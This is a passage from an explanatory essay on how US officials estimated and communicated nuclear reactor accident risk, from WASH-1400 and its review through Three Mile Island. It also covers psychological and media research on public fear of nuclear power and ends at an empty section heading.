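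Weinberg asked for trust more frankly. In July 1972 he wrote in the journal *Science* that nuclear scientists had made "a Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they required institutions vigilant and long-lived enough to look after reactors and radioactive waste. He thought the bargain was worth making, but opponents quoted the phrase as a confession. He had also been pressing Washington about reactor safety. In his memoirs he recalled that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, told him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. He lost his post in 1973. His candour may not have been the only reason, since he also favoured a different type of advanced reactor from the one the AEC wanted to build.

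### Trust the numbers

Once the case for safety depended on accidents being improbable, officials needed to show how small the odds were. Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, had proposed in 1969 that experts compare the risks and benefits of all technologies, and by his calculations nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. Regulators distrusted such figures. When General Electric put the chance of one kind of shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion, Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Outside experts estimated the chance of that failure at between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

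In March 1972 Hanauer nevertheless recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Hanauer wondered whether they dared to try before they knew how, and Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise. Others at the AEC wanted publicity. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey opposed estimating casualties and joked that he was against the study if it showed even one death. In May 1973 Rasmussen won him over with a rough estimate of one in a million, made before doing much of the analysis. That September, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. He published the draft eleven months later.

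The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. No core had ever melted in a large American power reactor of the kind it covered, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from how often parts fail and people make mistakes.

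The team began with event trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system that then has to act, such as emergency cooling or containment, works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its likelihood. Since nobody had records of entire safety systems failing, the team estimated those probabilities with fault trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the parts failing if all of them must fail, and adds them if any one failure is enough, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

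Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is sufficient, and each fails to start once in 100 tries. Both depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 tries. The chance that emergency cooling fails is

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 = 0.0011

and the chance of a core melt by this route is 1/1,000 × 0.0011, or about one in 900,000 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and added up the ones that ended in a melt.

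Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose the same crew maintains both pumps and disables both by mistake once in 200 times. The chance that emergency cooling fails then rises from 0.0011 to 0.0061, and a melt by this route becomes more than five times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks one can badly underestimate the risk even if every other number is correct.

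The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The AEC and its contractors had been producing very different figures for almost two decades:

| Year | Source of estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Experts polled by the AEC | Major accident | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1965 | Planning Research Corporation | Major accident | No more than 1 in 500 |
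| 1965 | Second estimate for the AEC | Major accident | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1973 | Rasmussen's rough estimate | Core melt with serious health effects | 1 in 1 million |
| 1974 | Draft of WASH-1400 | Core melt | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1975 | Final WASH-1400 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |

A core melt need not harm anyone outside the plant. Rasmussen's team thought that most melts would kill nobody, and that fewer than one in a hundred would kill ten or more people soon afterwards. But melts were far more likely than regulators had assumed. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while the team found more risk in small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

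The executive summary instead emphasised comparisons with other dangers. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking an American population centre and killing 1,000. The NRC said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Ray had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

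These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote disclosed this, and a later table gave some of the remaining harm. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. At the same probability, the study expected fewer than ten early deaths, so the comparisons left out far more harm than they included.

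### The review and the retreat

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with the NRC, complained that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty and asked for a new summary. The NRC appointed seven experts to review the work instead. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included both critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and recommended that the NRC use its methods more widely. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. According to the study's executive summary, the probabilities were right to within a factor of five either way. The panel found too little data, faulty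 statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, fires and earthquakes. Some errors made the risk look too high, because the team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.

The panel noted that the largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. If an event has not happened in that time, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that it happens less often than about once in 100 reactor-years. Any lower figure had to come from the calculation rather than from operating experience.

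The panel criticized the executive summary most harshly. Most of the public and policymakers read it in place of the report, but it included too little about the full consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates. Lewis told the NRC that someone had written it as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it was not really a summary.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told staff to attach the panel's criticism whenever they distributed the study, but it also supported wider use of the method. Newspapers gave a simpler account. A *Washington Post* headline said that the NRC had called the report unreliable, and the *New York Times* said that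 the agency had revoked its support. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme that month, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side analysis, defended the study. It argued that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and concluded that the stated range of error was too narrow by a factor of 13.

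Sixty-nine days after the NRC disowned the reassuring summary of WASH-1400, a small leak of cooling water that operators misread led to the core melt at Three Mile Island. The accident confirmed one of the study's most useful warnings, that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk. The Lewis panel had complained six months earlier that the NRC was neglecting these risks.

### What one core melt shows about the estimate

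If the chance of a melt is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of getting through one reactor-year without a melt is 1 − 1/20,000. The chance of getting through *N* independent reactor-years is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, which is very close to e^(−*N*/20,000). So

chance of at least one melt = 1 − e^(−*N*/20,000)

Adding up the yearly counts of operable US reactors gives about 500 reactor-years up to March 1979 and about 5,200 up to late 2026. The table shows the chance of at least one core melt by each date, using the study's estimate and the two ends of its claimed range.

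| Assumed chance per reactor-year | At least one melt by March 1979 | At least one melt by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 12% | 73% |

The March 1979 accident was weaker evidence against the study's estimate than it looked, because a single event gives little information about a rate. Under that estimate, the accident had only a 2.5 percent chance of happening by then. But by the usual 95 percent standard, one melt in 500 reactor-years fits any true rate between about one in 90 and one in 20,000, so the study's figure was just at the edge of that range. Stopping the count in March 1979 also exaggerates the case against the study, because the only reason to choose that date is that an accident had just happened.

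No other US power reactor has had a core melt since. One melt in 5,200 reactor-years is consistent with any rate between about one in 900 and one in 200,000 reactor-years, and the study's estimate is now well within that range. This does not prove the estimate correct, especially since utilities changed their plants and retrained their operators after the accident. The suggestion that the study was too pessimistic by a factor of 12 fits the record less well. If that factor applied to core melts, the chance of at least one by now would be about 2 percent.

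Worldwide experience looks worse. Ford cites a count of five damaged cores in about 14,000 reactor-years, or one in 2,800, and concludes that the world should expect a full or partial meltdown every six or seven years. But Chernobyl was a very different reactor design, and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, all at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three, or about one every eleven years. The formula also assumes that every reactor-year is independent, but the tsunami was a common-cause failure that affected several reactors at once.

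None of this can test the meteorite comparison, which concerned accidents that would kill 1,000 people soon afterwards. The study estimated that such an accident would happen once in 100 million reactor-years. At that rate, the US fleet would have one about every million years on average.

### Earning trust

The Three Mile Island accident, and officials' conflicting statements during it, ended the attempt to win people over with probabilities. In Wellock's account, the industry turned from publicity campaigns to strict compliance with the rules and better day-to-day operation. The NRC adopted five "Principles of Good Regulation": independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. This approach builds trust slowly, and one accident can undo the progress. Wellock compared it to that of the airlines, which regained the public's trust only through long periods without major crashes.

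Engineers continued to use the numbers. Saul Levine, the day-to-day manager of Rasmussen's team, had always wanted them to guide regulation more than public relations. After the accident the NRC paid for better studies of fire, earthquakes and human error, and in 1995 it formally endorsed probabilistic risk assessment. Progress was uneven, and the NRC did not issue a rule on total loss of electric power until 1988, although the study had identified it as a serious danger. The same kind of failure later led to the core meltdowns at Fukushima.

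### Honest error or overselling

The officials have a reasonable defence. Nobody, including them, knew how likely an accident was. The AEC itself published WASH-740, including its casualty figures and its admission that the probability of an accident was unknowable. It then paid for WASH-1400, which contradicted the one-in-a-million figure its own officials believed. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, said decades later that WASH-1400's accident frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important type of accident. The officials also seem to have been sincere. Thomas Murley, who took notes at the AEC's meetings on the study, told Ford, "We all believed our own bullshit back then." Ford, a critic of the industry for 50 years, notes that Wellock's book offers no evidence of a criminal conspiracy to hide the risks.

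M. V. Ramana, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, took the opposing view at the National Academies workshop, arguing that governments and the industry have consistently presented nuclear power as essential, cheap and safe, often inaccurately. He said that when accidents happen, officials and companies play them down, deny them or say they could not happen again. He also thinks overconfidence is itself dangerous because it leads to poor designs, inadequate safety studies and lax practice. The AEC's history supports this last point. After the agency decided that a meltdown was not credible, it cut back research on what a molten core would do.

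Ramana's charge could be true even if the officials were sincere. People who believed that reactors were safe could treat alarming results as misleading and reassuring ones as true, and the AEC repeatedly did so. It withheld the 1965 update partly because its methods were flawed and partly because of how the public might react. It blocked its advisers' letter about remote sites. Ramey, who was interested in the publicity value of comparisons with other risks, suggested them, and the AEC planned them before Rasmussen had any results to compare. The technical reports often stated what was not known, but the summaries, press releases and speeches usually left this out. The record therefore supports a charge that officials systematically oversold safety to the public, but not that they systematically lied about it. Ramana's claims about cost cover a longer period and many more countries, and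 the AEC's accident studies cannot settle them.

### Whether earlier disclosure would have helped

There is little evidence that the AEC should have published everything at once, and some evidence against it. The AEC published WASH-740 promptly, and opponents quoted it for the next two decades. The industry expected public hearings to reassure people, but Wellock told the workshop that hearings have generally not built trust. Members of the public often felt muzzled, and companies resented having to debate technical questions with people they considered unqualified.

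However, utilities ordered 109 reactors between 1966 and 1971 despite WASH-740, so frank publication did not destroy the industry. Keeping the update secret did at least as much damage as publishing it would have. The AEC could have explained the larger figures on its own terms in 1965, but instead had to explain them in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit, soon after a bruising public hearing and while Congress was considering whether to abolish the agency.

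The workshop's other speakers made suggestions but reported no tests of them. Ramana proposed discussing one plant at a time, admitting that an accident is possible, setting out the benefits and listening to the response. He doubted that a government in a hurry to build would do this. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chairman, praised Canada's approach to nuclear waste, in which the government asks for the public's views without a conclusion in mind. Nobody has done the study that would settle the matter, which would compare communities that learned of a danger early from officials with similar communities that learned of the same danger late from the officials' opponents.

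Early disclosure might have made people more likely to believe the AEC but less willing to accept its reactors. Samuel Jensch, who chaired the board that licensed the Indian Point plant north of New York City, later wrote that boards like his might have refused many licences had they known of the government's private doubts, and that this could have ended commercial nuclear power. Gilinsky (1979) faced a milder version of this problem. In *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, written four days after the NRC disowned the study's executive summary, he urged his fellow commissioners to publish a short explanation of why they considered it right to license reactors at all. He thought they should have done so long before.

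## How people judge nuclear risk

Gilinsky wanted the NRC to explain why it was right to license reactors. To do that, the NRC would have had to say how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, the engineering dean who proposed in 1969 that experts compare the risks of all technologies, thought he could infer the answer from the risks people already lived with. Psychologists who doubted his method began asking people directly, and nuclear power became their most striking case.

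### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, the record of long-established activities shows how much risk people accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, summarise the two conclusions he drew from data on several common industries and activities. One was that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit:

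acceptable risk ∝ benefit³

One conclusion was that the risk people accept from an activity rises with the cube of its benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous. The other was that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary one with the same benefit, such as eating food preservatives. Together, these imply that an involuntary activity must bring about ten times the benefit of a voluntary one for people to accept the same risk, since 1,000 is the cube of 10.

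The weak point in Starr's argument is the assumption that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative, and Starr himself warned that authorities or dogma could influence what the public accepts. When psychologists later asked people about a range of hazards, half of the answers were that the hazard should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption. The surveys did support his view that people tolerate more risk from beneficial activities, but they suggested that voluntariness was only one of several factors, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

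### Thirty hazards on nine scales

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the first of these surveys in 1978. They questioned 76 people in Oregon, all of them members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) or members' husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study as closely as they could with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

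In both studies, people judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some scored them by their benefit to society and others by the risk of dying. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. They also said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how much safer the activity should be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

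Ratings on the nine scales tended to move together. When people called a hazard voluntary, for example, they usually also called it controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a larger set of ratings. In 1978, two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation. One, which researchers came to call "unknown risk", was high for hazards that seemed new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. The other, "dread risk", was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. Nuclear power scored unusually high on both factors.

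These are the average ratings from 2013 for nuclear power and for medical X-rays, which also expose people to radiation:

| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Unknown to people exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
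| Catastrophic | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Of the 30 items, nuclear power was rated the most involuntary, the least controllable, the newest, the most dreaded and the most likely to be fatal. X-rays were rated close to it on the two knowledge scales but far below it on dread and catastrophe. If people had simply learned from the fallout dispute that every dose of radiation is dangerous, they should have been more worried about X-rays. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest, much as Weart does, that the link with nuclear weapons explains the difference. The ratings cannot be used to test this, and a simpler possible explanation is that patients usually agree to X-rays and hope to benefit from them personally.

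People ranked the 30 risks in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978. Nuclear power came second in 2013, behind handguns, but it was no longer an outlier on "unknown risk", where it ranked tenth. Both samples were too small for Fox-Glassman and Weber to measure such shifts precisely or explain them.

Dread also seems to have political consequences. Slovic and colleagues found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. But people do not always demand change when they think a risk is high. In 2013 people rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average considered that risk close to acceptable.

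### An ordinary year and a disastrous one

The same psychologists compared how four groups ranked the 30 items by risk (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979, *Rating the Risks*). League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people, ranked it eighth, and experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth.

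The experts were mostly judging how many people each activity kills. Their scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the best estimates of annual deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the three lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. Lay people expected nuclear power to cause few deaths in an average year. For a disastrous year, however, almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000.

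Even these estimates are too low to explain the ranking if "risk" means average deaths per year. If a reactor accident killed a million people once every 50 years, the average would be 20,000 deaths a year, less than half of the roughly 50,000 that American road accidents then caused. So anyone who ranked nuclear power above cars either expected far worse disasters than most respondents described, or gave extra weight to catastrophe or to something else about the hazard.

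*Rating the Risks* contrasts the lay estimates with the government's *Reactor Safety Study*, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths and put the odds against it at about two million to one in any year. The death toll excludes later cancers, and the AEC's 1965 draft had estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. A lay estimate of 10,000 was therefore well within the range of official estimates, but one of 100,000 was more than double the highest.

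The exact numbers may be unreliable in any case. When Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, the typical answer was 393. When they said that 80 million people catch influenza each year and asked how many die, the answers worked out to 6 per 100,000. Rewording a question about a familiar disease changed the estimate more than sixtyfold, so answers about an imagined reactor disaster are probably a better guide to how bad people thought it would be than to any number they had in mind.

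### Accidents as signals

Some analysts had proposed a formula for how seriously society should take an accident that kills *N* people:

social cost = *N*^*b*

If *b* is greater than 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts as worse than 100 accidents that kill one each. With *b* at 1.5, for example, the single large accident counts as 1,000 units of harm and the 100 small ones as 100 units in total. Slovic and colleagues objected that no formula based only on deaths could account for Three Mile Island. That accident killed nobody at the time, so the formula would put its harm at zero for any value of *b*, yet the accident greatly affected the whole nuclear industry.

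They proposed that people also treat an accident as a signal about future trouble. An accident in a new technology may show that experts don't understand it as well as they thought, while a crash on a familiar railway reveals little about the safety of railways.

An invented example shows that this can be sound reasoning. Suppose that early in 1979 someone is 90 percent sure of the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and gives a 10 percent chance to a rate of one in 500. Over the 500 or so reactor-years that American plants had run, the chance of at least one melt was 2.5 percent at the lower rate and 63 percent at the higher one. After the accident, Bayes' rule gives

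chance that the higher rate is right = (0.1 × 0.63) / (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.025) ≈ 0.74

Her estimate rises from 10 percent to 74 percent because of an accident that killed nobody. The same reasoning should have reassured her later, since American plants have had only one meltdown as of late 2026, and a rate of one per 500 reactor-years would have produced about ten.

How people interpret the signal from an accident depends on what they already believed. According to Slovic and colleagues, some people took Three Mile Island as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as proof that the safety systems worked. The media and other institutions help determine how far the signal spreads, a process researchers call the social amplification of risk.

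### How much the ratings explain

The first study drew its 76 participants from "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group". The 2013 sample was more varied, but 52 percent were Democrats, compared with 31 percent of the country. Surveys this small cannot show that Americans as a whole considered nuclear power the greatest risk, and the Active Club's answers suggest that many did not.

The analysis also used group averages, which can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose that ratings of dread and risk follow exactly the same pattern across hazards, with a variance of 1, but that each person adds unrelated quirks to both ratings, with a variance of 4. For one person, the correlation between the two ratings is

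1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

Averaging over 75 people shrinks the variance of the quirks to 4/75, and the correlation becomes

1 / (1 + 4/75) ≈ 0.95

The averages can therefore show why a group fears reactors more than bicycles, but they reveal little about why one person fears reactors more than another does. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the standard scales explain only a modest part of the differences between individuals, and that they miss people's sense that some technologies tamper with nature. Slovic and colleagues also recognised the problem with averages, and concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

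The two factors also don't always consist of the same scales. In 1978 the scale for whether a risk is voluntary belonged almost entirely to "unknown risk". In 2013 it was split evenly between the two factors, and the scale for control had moved mainly to "dread risk". Someone who attributes opposition to dread may therefore mean gut fear or having no say, depending on which study they have in mind.

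An experiment from 2019 tested whether dread changes what people choose, which ratings do not show. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) describes how Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone received the same information about the performance, emissions and health risks of six energy sources, but only half were told the sources' names. People who did not know which source was nuclear chose it for about 26 percent of their electricity. Seeing the name reduced that share by roughly a quarter, to about 19 percent. Some of that reduction may be reasonable, since the name also reminds people of waste and weapons, which figures on illness and death do not cover. The people who saw the name still did not reject nuclear power, since 19 percent is close to its share of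 electricity in the United States today.

### Politics and trust

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the more basic objection that psychologists were ignoring the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. In their cultural theory, people fear the dangers that fit their view of how society should work, so someone who distrusts big corporations will tend to fear the technologies that corporations run.

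The 1979 survey gives them some support. All four groups, including the experts, gave similar ratings on the nine scales. Members of the Active Club and the League agreed about what kind of hazard nuclear power was, but the League ranked it first and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The Active Club also thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other lay groups did. Attitudes to business might explain these differences, but dread cannot. Later surveys have found more opposition to nuclear power among women, people on the political left and people without a technical background, though the National Academies committee thought the political pattern might be changing.

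Two other critics, Otway and Thomas, argued in the same year that disputes over risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate, and who gets the benefits and the hazards. This would make trust central, which fits research in Britain. Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist at Cardiff University, summarised that research at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from the Social and Decision Sciences* (2022). People who live near nuclear plants view nuclear power more favourably than others do. Pidgeon attributes this to visible local benefits, consultation, and trust in the plant's managers, whom residents may know as neighbours. Their worries about safety and waste remain, and can resurface in tense times. He calls the wider British attitude "reluctant acceptance". Support grew slowly in the 2000s as advocates presented nuclear power as a way to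 limit climate change and secure energy supplies, but people still doubted that experts fully understood the risks.

Trust predicts acceptance in this research but may not cause it. People near a plant may accept it because it brings jobs or because objectors have moved away, and people who already like nuclear power may be more willing to trust its managers. Still, officials can raise or lower trust through their conduct, and the AEC's conduct lowered it.

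### Mistakes of fact and questions of value

Economists have often treated public fear of reactors as a costly error. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid risks and does too little about ordinary ones such as cars and diet. Slovic and colleagues wrote that fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "irrational" can describe either a false belief or a preference the speaker does not share.

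Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their participants thought that accidents kill as many people as diseases do, when diseases kill about 15 times as many. A likely reason is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. Many opponents of nuclear power expected to live to see a reactor accident that killed hundreds of thousands or even millions of people, an expectation that the record since then does not support.

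If vividness drives such judgements, any discussion of accidents might increase fear, even when the speaker means to reassure. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who lists all the improbable ways buried waste could leak, and a listener who had not realised that so much could go wrong. They offered this effect as an implication of their theory and did not test it on nuclear power.

Experts make related mistakes. The psychologists showed car mechanics a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with several major branches missing. The mechanics should have assigned about 44 percent of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned about 22 percent. In another study, seven leading engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would fail, each giving a range they thought had an even chance of being right. All seven ranges were wrong, which would happen only once in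 128 tries if each range had really had an even chance. A member of the public who doubted the *Reactor Safety Study*'s narrow margins of error was right, as the Lewis panel later confirmed.

Other concerns are about who chose a risk and who benefits from it, rather than about what will happen. The physicist Richard Wilson calculated in 1979 that living within five miles of a reactor for 50 years carried the same accident risk as driving 300 miles. A resident could accept that figure and still object, because a driver chooses the trip and benefits from it, while the resident may have had no say about the reactor and may get little from it. Repeating the figure does not answer that objection. The National Academies committee warns that comparing chosen risks with imposed ones can breed mistrust.

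Pidgeon distinguishes between fairness in who bears the risks and fairness in how officials decide. In focus groups run by researchers in his field, people often say that if small reactors are really so safe, the government should put them near the White House. At the National Academies workshop, a participant asked for an example of a community that had been able to choose its own energy technology, and nobody could name one.

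Preferences about consent and fairness can still rest on a factual mistake. Coal smoke also reaches people who never agreed to breathe it, and it kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Someone who opposes a reactor because it imposes a risk without consent, but accepts a coal plant instead, has either overlooked those deaths or applied the principle to nuclear power and not to coal.

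## How accidents, news and film moved public opinion

Most people learn about reactor accidents from journalists, film-makers and each other, so public reaction may depend heavily on how the accidents are described. Researchers disagree about whether it depends most on the story journalists tell, how much they publish, or how other people and institutions respond.

### Three accounts of news coverage

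In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American media had presented nuclear power since 1945. They looked for frames, the central ideas used to explain what an issue is about. They sampled network television news, the main newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on moments when nuclear power was in the news, from Hiroshima to Chernobyl.

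For the first two decades, journalists almost always framed nuclear power as "progress", the next step in technology, which made its opponents look afraid of the future. The historical article *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* links this story to faith in American ingenuity and the promise of a "technofix" for energy scarcity. The national press barely covered the partial meltdown at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in October 1966.

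Rival ways of framing nuclear power spread in the 1970s. In the "public accountability" frame, the companies that built reactors cared more about profit than safety, and officials let them hide the dangers. In the "runaway" frame, people had created a technology they could no longer control. Supporters also gained a new frame, "energy independence", after the 1973 oil embargo. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made "public accountability" and "runaway" the main ways of interpreting nuclear news. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. Chernobyl strengthened both frames.

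Gamson and Modigliani's study shows which interpretations Americans could easily find in each period, but it does not show that the new frames changed people's minds. They thought people form opinions from their own experience and conversations as well as from the media, and that journalists also respond to changes in the public mood.

In the early 1980s Allan Mazur, another sociologist, proposed that the quantity of coverage matters more than its content, and that opposition to a technology rises with the number of stories about it, even if the stories are balanced. The reasoning, as Sandman et al. (1993) explain it, is that a possible problem seems more likely once a reporter mentions it, so even technical details that experts find reassuring can worry an audience. Slovic and colleagues had made much the same point with their example of an engineer listing the ways buried waste could leak.

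Mazur's evidence was indirect, because he compared the amount of coverage in a given year with signs of opposition such as the size of demonstrations. Demonstrations attract reporters, so opposition may cause coverage as well as result from it. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, wrote that many researchers had cited the idea in the two decades since, but none had published new data on it. He then compared media content directly with public reactions, using material from an international project on biotechnology, and the results did not support Mazur's hypothesis. Nuclear power may be different, since hardly any biotechnology stories involved a disaster.

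The geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader account in 1988, the social amplification of risk. After an event such as a leak at a plant, scientists, reporters, officials and campaign groups pass on the news, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then act on what they hear by moving away, suing, protesting or voting. Their actions have further effects, such as new rules or a loss of confidence in other plants, which can do far more damage than the leak itself. The process can also work in reverse, leading people to ignore a serious hazard such as coal smoke.

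The three accounts conflict most clearly over reassuring news. Suppose a newspaper publishes a long, accurate series concluding that the local reactor is safe. Mazur would expect opposition to rise, because the series would keep readers thinking about accidents. On the framing account, the effect would depend on whether the series presents engineers solving a problem or a company answering accusations. Kasperson's group would want to know whether readers trust the newspaper and the company, and what local campaigners do next.

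Their framework can accommodate both of the other accounts because it counts the volume of information and its symbolic meaning among the things that amplify a risk. This makes it useful for describing an accident afterwards but poor at predicting which accident will cause an uproar. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, also criticises how researchers have applied it. They typically pick one famous event and search the news for that topic, which cannot show how much attention the event received compared with other risks. Research done this way would include Three Mile Island and overlook Fermi 1.

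Experiments can test frames more directly. In 2014 the political scientists Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook gave Americans different combinations of short statements about nuclear energy, then asked whether they supported it. An argument about its environmental benefits no longer raised support when people also read that politics had tainted the science, even if they read that scientists agreed about the benefits. A statement about health risks reduced support whether it came with a message about scientific progress or one about politicised science. The effect of the health statement therefore depended less on the frame than the effect of the environmental argument did, which fits Mazur's expectation that attention tends to hurt a technology. But the experiment measured answers given minutes after reading a few sentences, so it can't show how long such effects last.

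### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor had risen, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed that it had closed.

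Water and steam kept escaping through the valve. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. By 5:30, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*, the reactor had lost 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its cooling water. The crew stopped the leak at about 6:20 by closing a backup valve, but by then the top of the core was out of the water and the fuel was overheating. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, says in Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears, but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* that the molten fuel would eventually have melted through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The cleanup took more than a decade and cost almost $1 billion.

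The radioactive gas that escaped gave the two million people in the surrounding area an average dose of about 1 millirem, by official estimates, and nobody outside the plant more than 100. The linear no-threshold model gives the expected number of deaths:

2,000,000 people × 0.001 rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 1 death

About 400,000 of the same two million people would die of solid cancers anyway. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers in the area over the next six years. Such a review could not have detected a single extra death, though it might have detected a much larger toll. A few researchers, notably the epidemiologist Steve Wing, have argued that the release was larger than officials estimated.

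### What people heard

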